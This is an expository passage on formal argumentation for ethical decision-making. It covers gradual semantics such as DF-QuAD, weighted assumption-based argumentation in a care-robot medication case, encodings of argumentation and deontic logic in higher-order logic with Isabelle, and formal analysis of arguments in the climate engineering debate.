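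Suppose a competent patient is reluctant to accept a treatment for a painful but harmless condition. The claim that the doctor should press ahead has a neutral base score of 0.5. Its attackers are the patient's reluctance, at 0.8, and the side effects, at 0.5. Its one supporter is the pain relief the treatment would bring, at 0.6.

1. The combined attack is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9.
2. The combined support is 0.6.
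3. The attack exceeds the support by 0.3, so the final strength is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

The side effects raise the combined attack only from 0.8 to 0.9, because each further attacker closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Another rule, quadratic energy, adds the scores instead. It subtracts the attackers' total from the supporters' total to get d, here 0.6 − 1.3 = −0.7, and computes E = d² / (1 + d²), which is about 0.33. If d is negative, as it is here, the final strength is β × (1 − E), which gives 0.34. Otherwise it is β + (1 − β) × E. The Euler-based rule uses the same d but computes the final strength as 1 − (1 − β²) / (1 + βeᵈ).

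The three results are close, but they can differ in important cases. The table shows the results if the relief of pain scores 0.95 instead of 0.6.

| Rule | Supporter at 0.6 | Supporter at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.34 | 0.445 |
| Euler-based | 0.40 | 0.445 |

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports experiments with language models in which a claim counts as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. With that threshold, the doctor goes ahead under DF-QuAD but not under the other two rules. The results differ because the rules differ on whether the side effects count in full once the reluctance has been counted.

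Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, criticize all three rules. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker of strength 1 reduces an unsupported claim to 0, whatever its base score, but one supporter of strength 1 cancels any number of such attackers. The Euler-based rule never changes a base score of 1. Quadratic energy depends only on the difference between the total strengths of attackers and supporters. If every score is 1, a claim with seven attackers and five supporters therefore falls to 0.2, the same as a claim with two attackers and no supporters. One of their alternatives also depends on how large the difference is relative to the combined strength of attackers and supporters, and gives 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

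These examples rule out some behaviour but don't single out one correct rule. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues call the search for a universally best method of decision support "ill-posed" and recommend comparing methods in context with the help of domain experts. In the medical example, a doctor would need to judge whether the two objections are independent or partly overlap.

Han and colleagues also describe a version in which each link has a weight that multiplies the strength of the argument at its source. If mild confusion makes the patient's reluctance count for only half, its contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and under DF-QuAD the claim's final strength rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The weight weakens the attack without changing the strength of the reluctance.

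### Weighted principles in a medical case

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) try to use numbers without weighing moral principles against each other in advance. In their system, the principles are assumptions, the facts of the case are premises, and the conclusions prescribe actions. Only the facts have weights. An attack weighs as much as the weakest fact in the attacking argument. The user sets an inconsistency budget, which is the weight of the attacks that the system may ignore.

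Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medication. The patient's condition is severe (9 out of 10) and the mental risk is high (8 out of 10). The principle of beneficence, together with the risk of physical harm, supports giving the medication, while the principle of autonomy, together with the refusal, supports withholding it. Giving it despite the refusal violates autonomy, and withholding it despite the risk violates beneficence. With a budget of zero, there are two stable extensions, one for each principle. If the patient does not refuse, the system accepts both principles and the robot gives the medication.

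Baldi and colleagues then set the risk at 0.7 and the strength of the refusal at 0.9, which the software represents as 7 and 9. Each of the two attacks uses both facts, so each weighs 7. With a budget of at least 7, the system can ignore the conflict and produce a third extension, which contains both principles. No robot can follow this extension, because it prescribes both giving and withholding the medication, but the budget it requires measures how serious the conflict is.

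The cost is the same for both principles, so the budget does not favour either action. The recommendation instead depends on the actions' weights, which are 9 for withholding the medication and 7 for giving it. Baldi and colleagues therefore conclude that the system slightly recommends withholding it. A human operator can overrule the recommendation.

The recommendation is fragile because it depends on the risk being 0.7. Earlier in the paper, Baldi and colleagues give a risk of 95% for a patient with the same ratings for severity and mental capacity, and with that risk the system would recommend giving the medication. The patient's reduced mental capacity affects only the risk and does not weaken the refusal. The example therefore has no counterpart to c, the argument that settled the confused patient's case for every audience. A programmer could add one, and it would probably matter more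 than the exact weights.

### Do numbers presuppose a common scale?

Value pluralists have a reason to distrust all such calculations:

1. DF-QuAD subtracts combined attack from combined support, so equal amounts cancel out whatever values the arguments promote.
2. A reason based on autonomy can cancel a reason based on welfare in this way only if both values have a common scale.
3. Basic values have no common scale.
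4. Therefore, the final strength has no clear meaning when the arguments promote different basic values.

DF-QuAD's calculation uses more than the order of the scores, so one cannot answer step 2 by saying that the scores only put the reasons in order. A doctor who knows only how the reasons rank cannot use DF-QuAD. In the example of the reluctant patient, if the relief of pain scores 0.88, the final strength is 0.49, just below the threshold. Squaring the scores of the three reasons preserves their order but raises the final strength to 0.52, just above the threshold.

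Step 3 is more open to dispute. Yaacov attributes to Isaiah Berlin the view that values such as liberty, equality and loyalty have no common metric and often no clear hierarchy. This goes further than value pluralism, because a pluralist can accept that two values are irreducible and still think people can compare amounts of them. Such a pluralist would then have to explain what the scores measure.

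One way to avoid the objection is to use only rankings. Bench-Capon's audiences rank values without a unit of autonomy or welfare, and their rankings can differ, so the framework does not depend on one ranking being correct. But rankings ignore how much of each value is at stake, which is what made numbers attractive. A complete ranking also requires each audience to rank every pair of values, which someone who agrees with Berlin may be unable to do. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) nevertheless defines an audience as a complete ranking.

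*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) uses a partial order, which lets an audience leave some pairs of values unranked, and deletes an attack only if the attacker's value ranks below the target's. If a doctor cannot rank autonomy and welfare, both attacks between a and b succeed, and the competent patient's case again has two preferred extensions. This represents the doctor's view accurately but does not produce a decision. The doctor can still decide about the confused patient, because c defeats b without any ranking.

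Yaacov ties the weights to the context. The weight each reason contributes can change from case to case, so the comparison needs no general exchange rate between values. For example, people in a society with little crime may give privacy more weight than security, while people in a more dangerous one may accept some loss of privacy. But a system that has learned its weights from past cases can go wrong if further reasoning changes its interpretation of the present case. Yaacov notes that the weights may be correct for the situation as the system first interpreted it.

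Tying weights to context weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the scores within a single case still have to share a scale. Baldi and colleagues leave the principles unweighted, but comparing a refusal of 9 with a risk of 7 still treats a unit of refusal as equal to a unit of risk. Numbers are easier to defend for questions of fact, where they can express probabilities. A machine could therefore use numbers to assess whether the patient is confused and a ranking to handle the conflict between autonomy and welfare. Its designer would still have to make a value judgement about how probable the confusion must be before it defeats a refusal.

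### Where rankings and weights come from

All of these methods need inputs from outside, and even the list of values is part of how someone frames the problem. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention attempts to take the list from psychological theories, such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but find that researchers often still choose values to suit the problem.

The source of the ranking depends on the purpose of the discussion. In persuasion, the ranking that counts belongs to the person being persuaded, so the persuader has to learn it or try to change it. In deliberation, nobody has the authority to impose a ranking, so the participants have to look for one they can all accept. Courts can draw on earlier decisions, as they have in property disputes.

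In one of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples, a government's policy depends on how it ranks its budget, life and freedom. The government wants fewer road deaths and can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate motorists, which costs more. Suppose cameras would save lives by slowing drivers down. If the government ranks its budget first, life second and freedom third, it installs cameras. If it ranks freedom above life but still puts its budget first, it does nothing. If it has the money and ranks life first, the ranking does not decide between cameras and education, because the arguments for them attack each other and both promote life. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would then choose education, because it leaves privacy intact.

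Researchers can also infer rankings from how people live. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assigned value rankings to small-scale societies according to how much their members cooperate and trade. They report that these rankings predicted offers and rejections very close to those observed in 15 societies. This suggests a ranking can describe how people decide, but a designer still has to choose whose ranking a machine should follow.

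Numerical weights come from similarly varied sources. *Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support* (Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues, 2024) takes preferences from individual users. Baldi and colleagues use expert rules to turn medical ratings into a risk score, and describe an earlier system, MedEthEx, that learned from the judgements of medical ethicists. Han and colleagues either start from a neutral 0.5 or have a language model provide the score. Yaacov proposes learning weights from a community's moral choices, within limits that exclude indefensible views, but does not settle whether to follow experts, laypeople or both.

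When a machine has to justify its decisions, it matters whether people can contest these inputs. A relative who disagrees with how a hospital ranks two values can give a reason for reversing them, and a programmer can add that reason to the graph as an argument. A risk of 0.7 is harder to dispute unless the hospital explains how it arrived at the figure.

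## Encoding argumentation in higher-order logic

The patient's case is small enough to work out every extension by hand. A machine that may override a refusal has to compute them, and its programmers need to know that their definitions are correct. Steen and Fuenmayor translate abstract argumentation into higher-order logic (HOL) so that existing software can compute extensions and check general claims about them. Other researchers have translated logics of obligation into HOL in the same way.

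### Types, functions and sets

Every expression in HOL has a type. One basic type contains the two truth values, and other basic types contain individuals, such as arguments. If A and B are types, A ⇒ B is the type of functions that take an object of type A and return one of type B.

In HOL, a property of arguments is a function that takes an argument and returns a truth value, and a set of arguments is the same kind of function. For example, the set {a, c} returns true for a and c and false for everything else. It is written λx. (x = a or x = c), where "λx." means "the function that takes x and returns what follows". So if S is a set, "S x" means that x belongs to S.

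A relation takes two objects, one after the other. In the case of the confused patient, the arguments for and against treatment (a and b) attack each other, and the argument from confusion (c) attacks b. The attack relation is:

att = λx. λy. (x = a and y = b) or (x = b and y = a) or (x = c and y = b)

So "att c b" is true and "att b c" is false. Applying att to c alone returns {b}, the set of arguments that c attacks.

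Unlike first-order logic, HOL lets us quantify over sets of arguments ("for every set T") as well as individual arguments ("for every argument x"). Its types prevent this from leading to paradoxes. A set of arguments has a different type from an argument, so the claim that a set belongs to itself is not a well-formed formula.

### Semantics as formulas

The table gives the main definitions in slightly simplified notation. ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

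| Notion | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| S is conflict-free | ∀x. ∀y. (S x and S y) → not att x y | No member of S attacks a member of S. |
| S defends x | ∀y. att y x → ∃z. (S z and att z y) | For every attacker of x, some member of S attacks it. |
| S is complete | S is conflict-free and ∀x. (S x ↔ S defends x) | S has no internal attacks, and its members are exactly the arguments it defends. |
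| S is grounded | S is complete and ∀T. (T is complete → ∀x. (S x → T x)) | S is complete, and every complete set contains all its members. |

"Complete" and "grounded" are functions in HOL that take an attack relation and a set and return a truth value, so a semantics is a property of sets. Of the two, only the formula for grounded extensions quantifies over sets. The competent patient's case shows why this is necessary. The sets {a} and {b} are both complete, but {a} is not grounded, because taking {b} as T gives a complete set that lacks a. Preferred extensions need the same kind of quantifier, since no larger admissible set may contain them.

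The formulas leave the type of the arguments open, so they apply to letters, English sentences and formulas of another logic. Because a type may also contain objects that play no part in the dispute, Steen and Fuenmayor use quantifiers that cover only the arguments in the framework. A labelling is a function from arguments to one additional type, whose members are In, Out and Undecided.

### Computing extensions

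Steen and Fuenmayor work in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof and accepts the proof only if a small core of trusted rules can reproduce it. Two tools save the user much of the work. Sledgehammer sends a claim to external automatic provers and, if one of them succeeds, tries to rebuild the proof inside Isabelle. Nitpick, a model finder, systematically searches finite structures for one that makes a formula true or, if the user wants a counterexample, false.

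Nitpick can also find extensions and labellings, since each is an object that makes a formula true. In the morphine dispute, for example, two rival principles (r and s) attack each other, both attack the family's objection (q), and q attacks the argument for giving morphine (p). If a user asks for a preferred labelling, Nitpick may return the one with p and r In and the other two arguments Out. To get all of them, the user asks for a set that contains every preferred labelling and no others. The only such set contains the labelling with p and r In and the one with p and s In.

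The user can add any condition that HOL can express, whereas a specialised solver supports only the queries its designers built in. If the condition is that s is In, only the labelling with p and s remains. If the condition is instead that p is Out, no preferred labelling qualifies. A search through all the labellings of this small graph shows that every coherent position favours morphine.

### Checking claims about every framework

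In higher-order logic (HOL), the attack relation can be a variable, so a claim can be stated for all attack relations at once. A solver that handles one graph at a time cannot prove such a claim. Steen and Fuenmayor used this approach in HOL to prove that labellings correspond to extensions.

A model finder can also expose false claims of this kind. For example, Dung proved that an admissible set remains admissible when one adds an argument it defends. The natural restatement for labellings is false. If the In arguments of an admissible labelling defend z, relabelling z as In does not always give another admissible labelling. In an admissible labelling, every attacker of an In argument must be Out and every Out argument must have an attacker that is In, but an Undecided argument needs no justification.

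This labelling version is false. A counterexample is a chain of three arguments, in which x attacks y and y attacks z:

1. Label x In and leave y and z Undecided. This labelling is admissible, because nothing obliges anyone to label y Out.
2. The set {x} defends z, because x attacks z's only attacker.
3. Relabel z as In. Its attacker y is still Undecided, so the new labelling is not admissible.

Dung's result avoids this problem because a set records only which arguments are accepted. A correct labelling version must ensure that y is Out, for instance by requiring it in advance.

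The mistake is easy to miss on paper and could affect a decision. A program that relied on the false version might accept the argument for treating the confused patient while leaving the refusal Undecided. The doctor would then treat the patient without an answer to the refusal.

### Acceptance conditions in HOL

*An Encoding of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks into Higher-Order Logic* (Martina and Steen, 2023) extends the approach to frameworks in which each argument has its own acceptance condition. In HOL, this condition is a function that takes a set of accepted parents and returns a truth value.

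Martina and Steen represent a three-valued position as a pair of sets. X contains the arguments whose status is settled, and v contains those that are accepted. Suppose the thermometer is faulty (e) and nobody has talked to the patient. A cautious reasoner accepts e, rejects the temperature reading (d) and the argument from confusion (c), and leaves a and b undecided. Then X = {c, d, e} and v = {e}.

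Isabelle verified the standard relations between the semantics, and Nitpick refuted their converses. One counterexample is the smallest circular support, a single argument that is acceptable if and only if it is accepted. Accepting the argument satisfies its condition and so gives a two-valued model, but stable semantics excludes this model because the argument's only justification is itself.

Some proofs needed human help. Martina and Steen had to prove an intermediate result before they could show that every preferred position is complete. They also had to supply several lemmas before Sledgehammer could prove that two-valued models and stable models coincide in attack-only frameworks. Someone designing a new semantics can therefore expect to find counterexamples to false claims quickly, but may have to supply intermediate results to get true claims proved.

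### A logic of obligation inside HOL

The nodes of these graphs have no content so far. *A Flexible Approach to Argumentation Framework Analysis using Theorem Proving* points out that in HOL they can be formulas of another logic. Representing norms this way means embedding a deontic logic in HOL.

Standard Deontic Logic relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A statement such as "the doctor treats the patient" is true at some worlds and false at others, so its type in HOL is world ⇒ truth value. Let R w v mean that v is ideal by the norms in force at w. Obligation (O) and permission (P) then have short definitions:

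- O p = λw. ∀v. (R w v → p v). At w, p is obligatory if p is true at every ideal world.
- P p = λw. ∃v. (R w v and p v). At w, p is permitted if p is true at some ideal world.

Similar definitions for "not" and "if" complete the embedding. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, explain that such definitions give the basic modal logic K, and that adding conditions on R gives stronger logics. If every world has at least one ideal world, the result is KD, in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted. This is because if p is true at every ideal world, and there is at least one, then p is true at some ideal world. Without the condition, a single world with no ideal world is a counterexample, because every p is obligatory there and none is permitted.

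The definitions also imply that conflicting obligations make everything obligatory. If the doctor ought to treat the patient and ought not to, no world can be ideal, so any statement is trivially true at every ideal world. KD avoids this only by ruling out the conflict. Neither result is acceptable in a hospital, so researchers need a convenient way to try other logics.

### The LogiKEy method

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, developed LogiKEy for such experiments. It has four layers:

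- **The base logic** is HOL.
- **The object logics** are embedded logics, such as a deontic logic, and combinations of them.
- **The domain theories** state the content of a law or an ethical theory in an object logic.
- **The applications** test these theories on concrete cases.

If a case gives an absurd result, the developer can revise the domain theory or replace its underlying logic, then run the case again. Most earlier tools had a fixed logic.

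One case study by Benzmüller and colleagues concerns European data protection law. An organisation must process personal data lawfully, and if it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase the data. The duty to erase applies only after the organisation has broken the first duty, and Standard Deontic Logic is known to handle such fallback duties badly. Benzmüller and colleagues instead embed Lennart Åqvist's system E, which ranks worlds from better to worse. Erasure is obligatory given unlawful processing if the organisation erases the data in all the best worlds where the unlawful processing occurred. A larger case study formalises the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other people's rights to freedom and wellbeing.

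Benzmüller and colleagues want to use such theories to check the actions of AI systems. One component proposes an action, and a separate reasoner tests it against the encoded norms before the system carries it out. The check works regardless of how the first component works, so it could also apply to a neural network. The reasoner must be given an accurate description of the situation because it cannot produce one itself.

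Several object logics can coexist in HOL because each embedded formula is an ordinary HOL expression. In the patient's case, the temperature reading can be a plain HOL statement while the duty to treat is a function on worlds, and one formula can mention both. Different arguments in one dispute can therefore use different logics, which is what logical pluralism means in formal argumentation. An embedding that consists only of definitions adds no axioms, so it cannot introduce a contradiction. Users can also apply Sledgehammer and Nitpick to each new logic without writing a prover for it.

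### Does the embedding capture the right logic?

A mistake in an embedding would mean that the software proves theorems about a logic other than the intended one. The definitions of O and P form a shallow embedding, in which a formula is its meaning, a function on worlds. In a deep embedding, formulas are data, like expressions in a programming language, and a separate function evaluates them. This makes it possible to reason about the formulas themselves, for example about the effect of substituting a term for a variable.

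*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) compares deep and shallow embeddings of a simple modal logic in Isabelle, which proved automatically that they agree on every formula. Of the two shallow embeddings, the maximal one carries the set of worlds, the relation R and the truth values of the basic statements through every formula, while the minimal one keeps them fixed in the background. Benzmüller also counted how often Sledgehammer and Nitpick succeeded with each embedding.

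| Embedding | Proofs found for 38 valid statements | Counterexamples found for 5 invalid statements |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal shallow | 36 | 5 |
| Maximal shallow | 34 | 4 |
| Deep | 33 | 5 |

With so few statements, the differences in the table are weak evidence. A plausible reason for them is that the minimal embedding produces much shorter formulas when Isabelle replaces the defined symbols with their definitions. Isabelle's trusted methods failed to rebuild some of the proofs that the external provers found, two for the minimal embedding and four for the maximal one.

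Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, extend the method to statements about individuals, such as "every patient ought to receive care". The main difficulty was that the logic has only as many variables as there are natural numbers, while a domain of individuals may be larger, as the set of real numbers is. The variables of the minimal embedding may therefore not cover every individual. They used Isabelle to verify a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, according to which every model contains a countable part that makes the same formulas true. This allowed them to prove the embeddings equivalent for domains of any size.

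Many of the other logics in LogiKEy still rely on proofs on paper. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) name extending the machine-checked proofs to more of these logics as a priority. Until logics like system E have such proofs, the results about data protection depend partly on human checking.

The method also works outside Isabelle. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) ports an embedding of higher-order modal logic to Lean, another proof assistant. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) verifies each of its theorems in both Isabelle and Lean. Its author wrote the Lean version and parts of the Isabelle version with Anthropic's Claude. The proof assistants check every step, so they would catch an error by the AI model in a proof, but they could miss one in a definition. Proofs that an embedding is faithful therefore matter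 more as AI models write more of the code.

### Is one classical host still pluralism?

*Many Logics, One Methodology* argues against what it calls "logical imperialism", the adoption of one logic as the fixed basis for all formal work. Its example is the convention in some mathematical libraries that 1/0 = 0. This saves work because (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z then holds even when z is zero. But later users, including AI systems, may mistake the convention for a mathematical truth. Similarly, a hospital system built on KD has the built-in assumption that duties never conflict, and its users may never learn that this was a design choice.

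An obvious objection to LogiKEy is that it replaces many logics with one, since every embedding is written in classical HOL. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto reply that they chose HOL for practical reasons, namely its expressiveness and good automatic provers, and that users can examine and replace the object logic and, to some extent, HOL itself. They cite the philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, whose encoding in HOL revealed a paradox that had returned unnoticed.

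The reply works better for the embedded logics than for the higher-order logic that hosts them. Proofs about an embedded logic still depend on classical principles, such as that every statement is either true or false. This hardly matters for a dispute with finitely many arguments, because one can check whether a set defends an argument by going through the attacks. Logicians who reject the classical principle in general accept it for questions one can settle this way.

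### Expressiveness and speed

Because HOL is so expressive, validity in it is only semi-decidable. A complete prover will eventually find a proof of any valid claim, but it may search forever if the claim is invalid, so a long search without a result doesn't show whether the claim is valid. Nitpick helps by finding counterexamples, but only finite ones, so it can't help with a logic whose models are all infinite, such as Emiliano Lorini's T-STIT, a logic of agents' choices over time.

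Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre answer that undecidability often did not hinder experiments in their case studies, and that HOL has decidable fragments. For example, formulas of propositional modal logic translate into the guarded fragment of first-order logic, where a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. Isabelle can pass such problems to fast solvers designed for them.

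Finding the extensions of a finite graph is always decidable, so the difficulty is speed. The published HOL examples have only a few arguments, far fewer than specialised solvers can handle. Martina and Steen say they do not mean to replace established methods for large frameworks. It makes more sense to use HOL for checking definitions and translations, and a solver for computing the results. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a language with a similar division for AI agents that do scientific research. A checker first verifies each argument's structure, and a compiler then turns the arguments into a Dung framework. An attack on one step becomes an attack on every argument that contains the step. The system reports the grounded labelling by default, because there is always exactly one.

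In 2021 Steen and Fuenmayor left bipolar and recursive frameworks for future work. The encoding of acceptance conditions now covers support in a general form, but Martina and Steen still list the bipolar subclass, in which every link is an attack or a support, as future work. Researchers studying recursive frameworks have mostly turned to simpler logics. Tang's propositional encoding covers attacks and supports at any depth. Tang objects that the quantifiers and complex predicates of first-order encodings make it hard to use lightweight solvers, and this objection applies even more strongly to HOL.

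No HOL encoding of recursive frameworks appears to exist yet, but the basic definitions would be short. One could give attacks a type of their own, with functions src and tgt that return an attack's source and target. If S is the set of accepted arguments and G the set of attacks in force, an argument or attack x is defeated under this condition:

∃r. (G r and S (src r) and tgt r = x)

In words, x is the target of some attack that is in force and has an accepted source. Such an encoding would be slow on large graphs, but it would be useful for examining disagreements over how to define these frameworks. For instance, Modgil's grounded extension can contain an argument that is missing from one of the preferred extensions. The smallest graph on which this happens has only a few arguments, so Nitpick could probably have found it before the definition was published.

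## Attack and support as claims to be proved: the climate engineering debate

In the encodings described so far, a programmer enters the attacks and supports by hand. Software can then find the extensions, but it cannot check whether an attack or support belongs in the graph. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, treat each attack or support as a claim that needs a proof. They tried this on the ethics of climate engineering, a real dispute for which two philosophers had already drawn a large graph.

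### The maps

Climate engineering is large-scale technical intervention in the climate system to offset human-made climate change. Some methods reflect more sunlight back into space, and others remove carbon dioxide from the air. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research commissioned a study of the moral arguments from Gregor Betz and Sebastian Cacean, who finished it in spring 2011 and published an updated English version, *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering*, in 2012. Its argument maps contain 14 theses and 106 arguments about whether to research these methods and whether to use them. Scientists still find the subject hard to discuss, as Fitzgerald, Van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2026) report in *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance*.

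Betz and Cacean think that in a democracy elected decision-makers should choose the aims of policy, so an ethics expert should say only which conclusions follow from which premises. A thesis with many supporting arguments on the map may still be false. The main use of the maps is to check whether a position is coherent. The book's last chapter, *Coherent Positions and their Logico-argumentative Implications*, does this for four sample positions. For example, someone who wants to develop cloud brightening because it costs less than cutting emissions must reject the thesis that cutting emissions takes priority. They must also name a false premise in each of the five arguments for that thesis, but they need not explain why it is false.

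Betz and Cacean wrote out only some of the arguments as premises and a conclusion. They sketched the others in a sentence or two and drew the links they thought likely. They warn that only a full reconstruction can reveal the hidden assumptions and show how the arguments are really related, so many of the links are provisional.

### Links as theorems

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define an argument as a set of premises with a conclusion, written in some logic. Two definitions then turn links into statements that a theorem prover can check:

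- A attacks B if A's conclusion is inconsistent with B's premises.
- A supports B if A's conclusion entails at least one of B's premises.

Several arguments can also jointly attack or support another through their combined conclusions. The arguments may use different logics, because these all translate into higher-order logic (HOL), in which the attack or support link is stated. If the model finder produces a counterexample to a link, the analyst looks for an unstated premise that would make the link hold.

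Every finished argument in this approach is a deduction, so any weakness must lie in a premise. In the patient's case, confusion undercuts the step from the refusal to "do not treat". Under this approach, an analyst would write that step as a premise, "a refusal always rules out treatment", and the argument from confusion would contradict it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose deductions partly because the logic of their proof assistant is monotonic and non-monotonic logics often slow the provers down.

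They formalised eight arguments from the part of the map that Betz and Cacean call the ethics of risk.

| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| A22 | Deployment is undesirable because it is morally wrong. |
| A45 | Deployment has no safe exit, since stopping abruptly would cause catastrophic climate change. |
| A46 | Institutions may be unable to control a risky technology over long periods. |
| A47 | Climate engineering is irreversible. |
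| A48 | Irreversible interventions narrow the options of future generations unacceptably. |
| A49 | Deployment is wrong as long as nobody can reliably predict its side effects. |
| A50 | Mitigation, meaning cutting emissions, is also partly irreversible and has unforeseen side effects. |
| A51 | Nobody ever completely foresees the consequences of an action. |

In their version of the graph, A45, A46 and A49 each support A22, and A47 and A48 support it jointly. A50 attacks A48 and A49, and A51 attacks A49.

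### Abrupt termination

The formal version of A45 uses the modal logic K, in which "possibly p" is true at a world if p is true at some world possible from there. One premise is that stopping the deployment abruptly leads to catastrophe. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller add a premise that the original leaves unstated, that someone may stop it abruptly. It follows that a catastrophe is possible.

To support A22, this conclusion must entail that deployment is wrong. Nitpick finds a counterexample, as one would expect, because nothing yet connects catastrophe with wrongness. With one more premise, the proof takes three lines:

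1. A catastrophe is possible (the conclusion of A45).
2. If a catastrophe is possible, deployment is wrong (the added premise).
3. So deployment is wrong (the first premise of A22).

The proof is trivial, but it isolates a strong moral principle in line 2. Betz and Cacean make a similar point informally. Anyone who rejects an action because of one harmful effect must assume that no other moral reason outweighs that effect. A45 is one of their examples. A person who thinks the risk worth taking can therefore accept everything in A45 and still reject the support.

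The lesser-evil argument, one of the most important on the other side, also challenges line 2. According to this argument, unchecked climate change may become so severe that the worst outcome of deployment would be less bad than the worst outcome of doing nothing. If line 2 is an instance of a general rule that any option with a possible catastrophe is wrong, then doing nothing is also wrong under that rule. Defenders of line 2 need a reason why it applies to deployment in particular.

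### A choice of logic that acts as a premise

The formal version of A46 has two premises: institutions may lose control of the technology, and if they lose control, a catastrophe is possible. The conclusion is again that a catastrophe is possible. Nitpick finds a counterexample to this argument in K, although it looks valid.

Three worlds are enough for a countermodel. Only world 2 is possible from world 1, and institutions have lost control only in world 2. World 3, where a catastrophe happens, is possible from world 2 but not from world 1. So at world 1 it is possible that a catastrophe is possible, but a catastrophe is not possible. If world 2 is also possible from itself and from world 3, both premises are true at every world, but the conclusion is false at world 1.

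Fuenmayor and Benzmüller repair A46 by moving to the logic K4, which requires possibility to be transitive, so whatever is possible from a possible world is itself possible. They could have stayed in K and added the premise "if it is possible that a catastrophe is possible, then a catastrophe is possible". This would have had the same effect on A46, so the choice of logic works like a premise. In HOL the two repairs are almost the same, because a condition on worlds and an ordinary assumption are both formulas.

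Transitivity is a safe assumption if "possible" means that something might happen at some time, but it fails if "possible" means "could happen within ten years", since two such steps may take twenty years. A46 is about control over long periods, so a critic could reasonably ask which meaning it uses. Readers would miss this question if a report called A46 valid without naming the logic.

A46 then supports A22 through the same added premise as A45. That premise is stronger than it looks because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalise "deployment is wrong" as a truth value that does not vary between worlds. If a catastrophe is possible from even one world, however remote, deployment is therefore wrong in every world. The premises of A46 guarantee that there is such a world, where institutions have lost control. Together with the added premise, they therefore entail that deployment is wrong even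 in K, and the stronger logic is needed only for the intermediate conclusion. If wrongness could vary between worlds, this entailment would not hold in K. Combining two logics in one link can thus introduce an assumption that neither argument contains.

### Is mitigation wrong too?

A50 is meant to embarrass people who reject climate engineering as irreversible, since it points out that cutting emissions is irreversible too. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalise A48 as the principle that every irreversible intervention is wrong. It has no separate premises, so they count a conflict with the principle itself as an attack. The proof again needs an addition:

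1. Every irreversible intervention is wrong (A48).
2. Mitigation is irreversible (part of A50).
3. So mitigation is wrong.
4. Mitigation is not wrong (the added premise).

Lines 1 and 2 are consistent, so someone could accept both and conclude that mitigation is wrong. The attack exists only for people who also accept line 4. With the same addition, A50 and A51 both attack A49. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller complete A49 with the premise that all interventions with unpredictable side effects are wrong.

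Few participants in the debate would deny line 4. Betz and Cacean report that most even consider mitigation preferable to climate engineering. A defender of A48 would do better to dispute line 2. In the original wording, mitigation is irreversible only "to some extent", but the formula omits this qualification. Betz and Cacean's map also includes an argument that changes in behaviour are much more reversible than technical interventions. If A48 applied only to highly irreversible interventions, a defender of A50 would have to show that mitigation is one of them.

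### Where the two maps differ

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller redrew part of Betz and Cacean's map. In the original, A48 supports A47, and A50 attacks A47. In the new version, A47 and A48 jointly support A22, and A50 attacks A48. The change makes sense if A47 contains only the sentence "climate engineering is irreversible". That sentence is a reason against deployment only when combined with a principle about irreversible interventions, and the irreversibility of mitigation is no reason to doubt that climate engineering is irreversible.

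However, Betz and Cacean explain that A47 assumes a prohibition of irreversible interventions, which A48 justifies by appealing to the options of future generations. On this reading, both original arrows are correct, because A48 supports the unstated prohibition and A50 attacks it. The formalisation turns A48 into the prohibition itself, and future generations no longer appear in any formula.

The two analyses disagree more sharply about A49. Betz and Cacean wrote this argument out in full:

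1. Further research cannot rule out catastrophic side effects.
2. If it cannot, nobody will ever be able to predict the side effects reliably.
3. Deploying a risk technology is wrong as long as nobody can reliably predict its side effects.
4. Climate engineering is a risk technology.

Betz and Cacean conclude that neither A50 nor A51 seems to challenge any premise of A49, while Fuenmayor and Benzmüller prove that both attack it. Both results can be right because the two versions of A49 differ in what they prohibit. Betz and Cacean's version prohibits only risk technologies, and a defender can deny that mitigation is one. The formal version prohibits every intervention with unpredictable side effects, so a single acceptable intervention of that kind refutes it. The proof assistant guarantees that the attack follows from the formulas, but it cannot show which formulas express what the participants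 meant.

### Does the case against deployment survive?

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller prove the links but do not work out which arguments a reasoner should accept. The following calculation is an addition to their work. It uses their graph, treats A47 and A48 as a single supporter where only one is required, and assumes for the evidential reading that every argument except A22 can stand without support.

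Nothing attacks A45, A46, A47, A50 or A51, so a cautious reasoner accepts all five. A50 defeats A48 and A49. Whether A22 is accepted then depends on how support is interpreted.

| Reading of support | A48 and A49 defeated | A45 and A46 defeated as well |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary, every supporter required | A22 falls | A22 falls |
| Necessary, at least one required | A22 stands | A22 falls |
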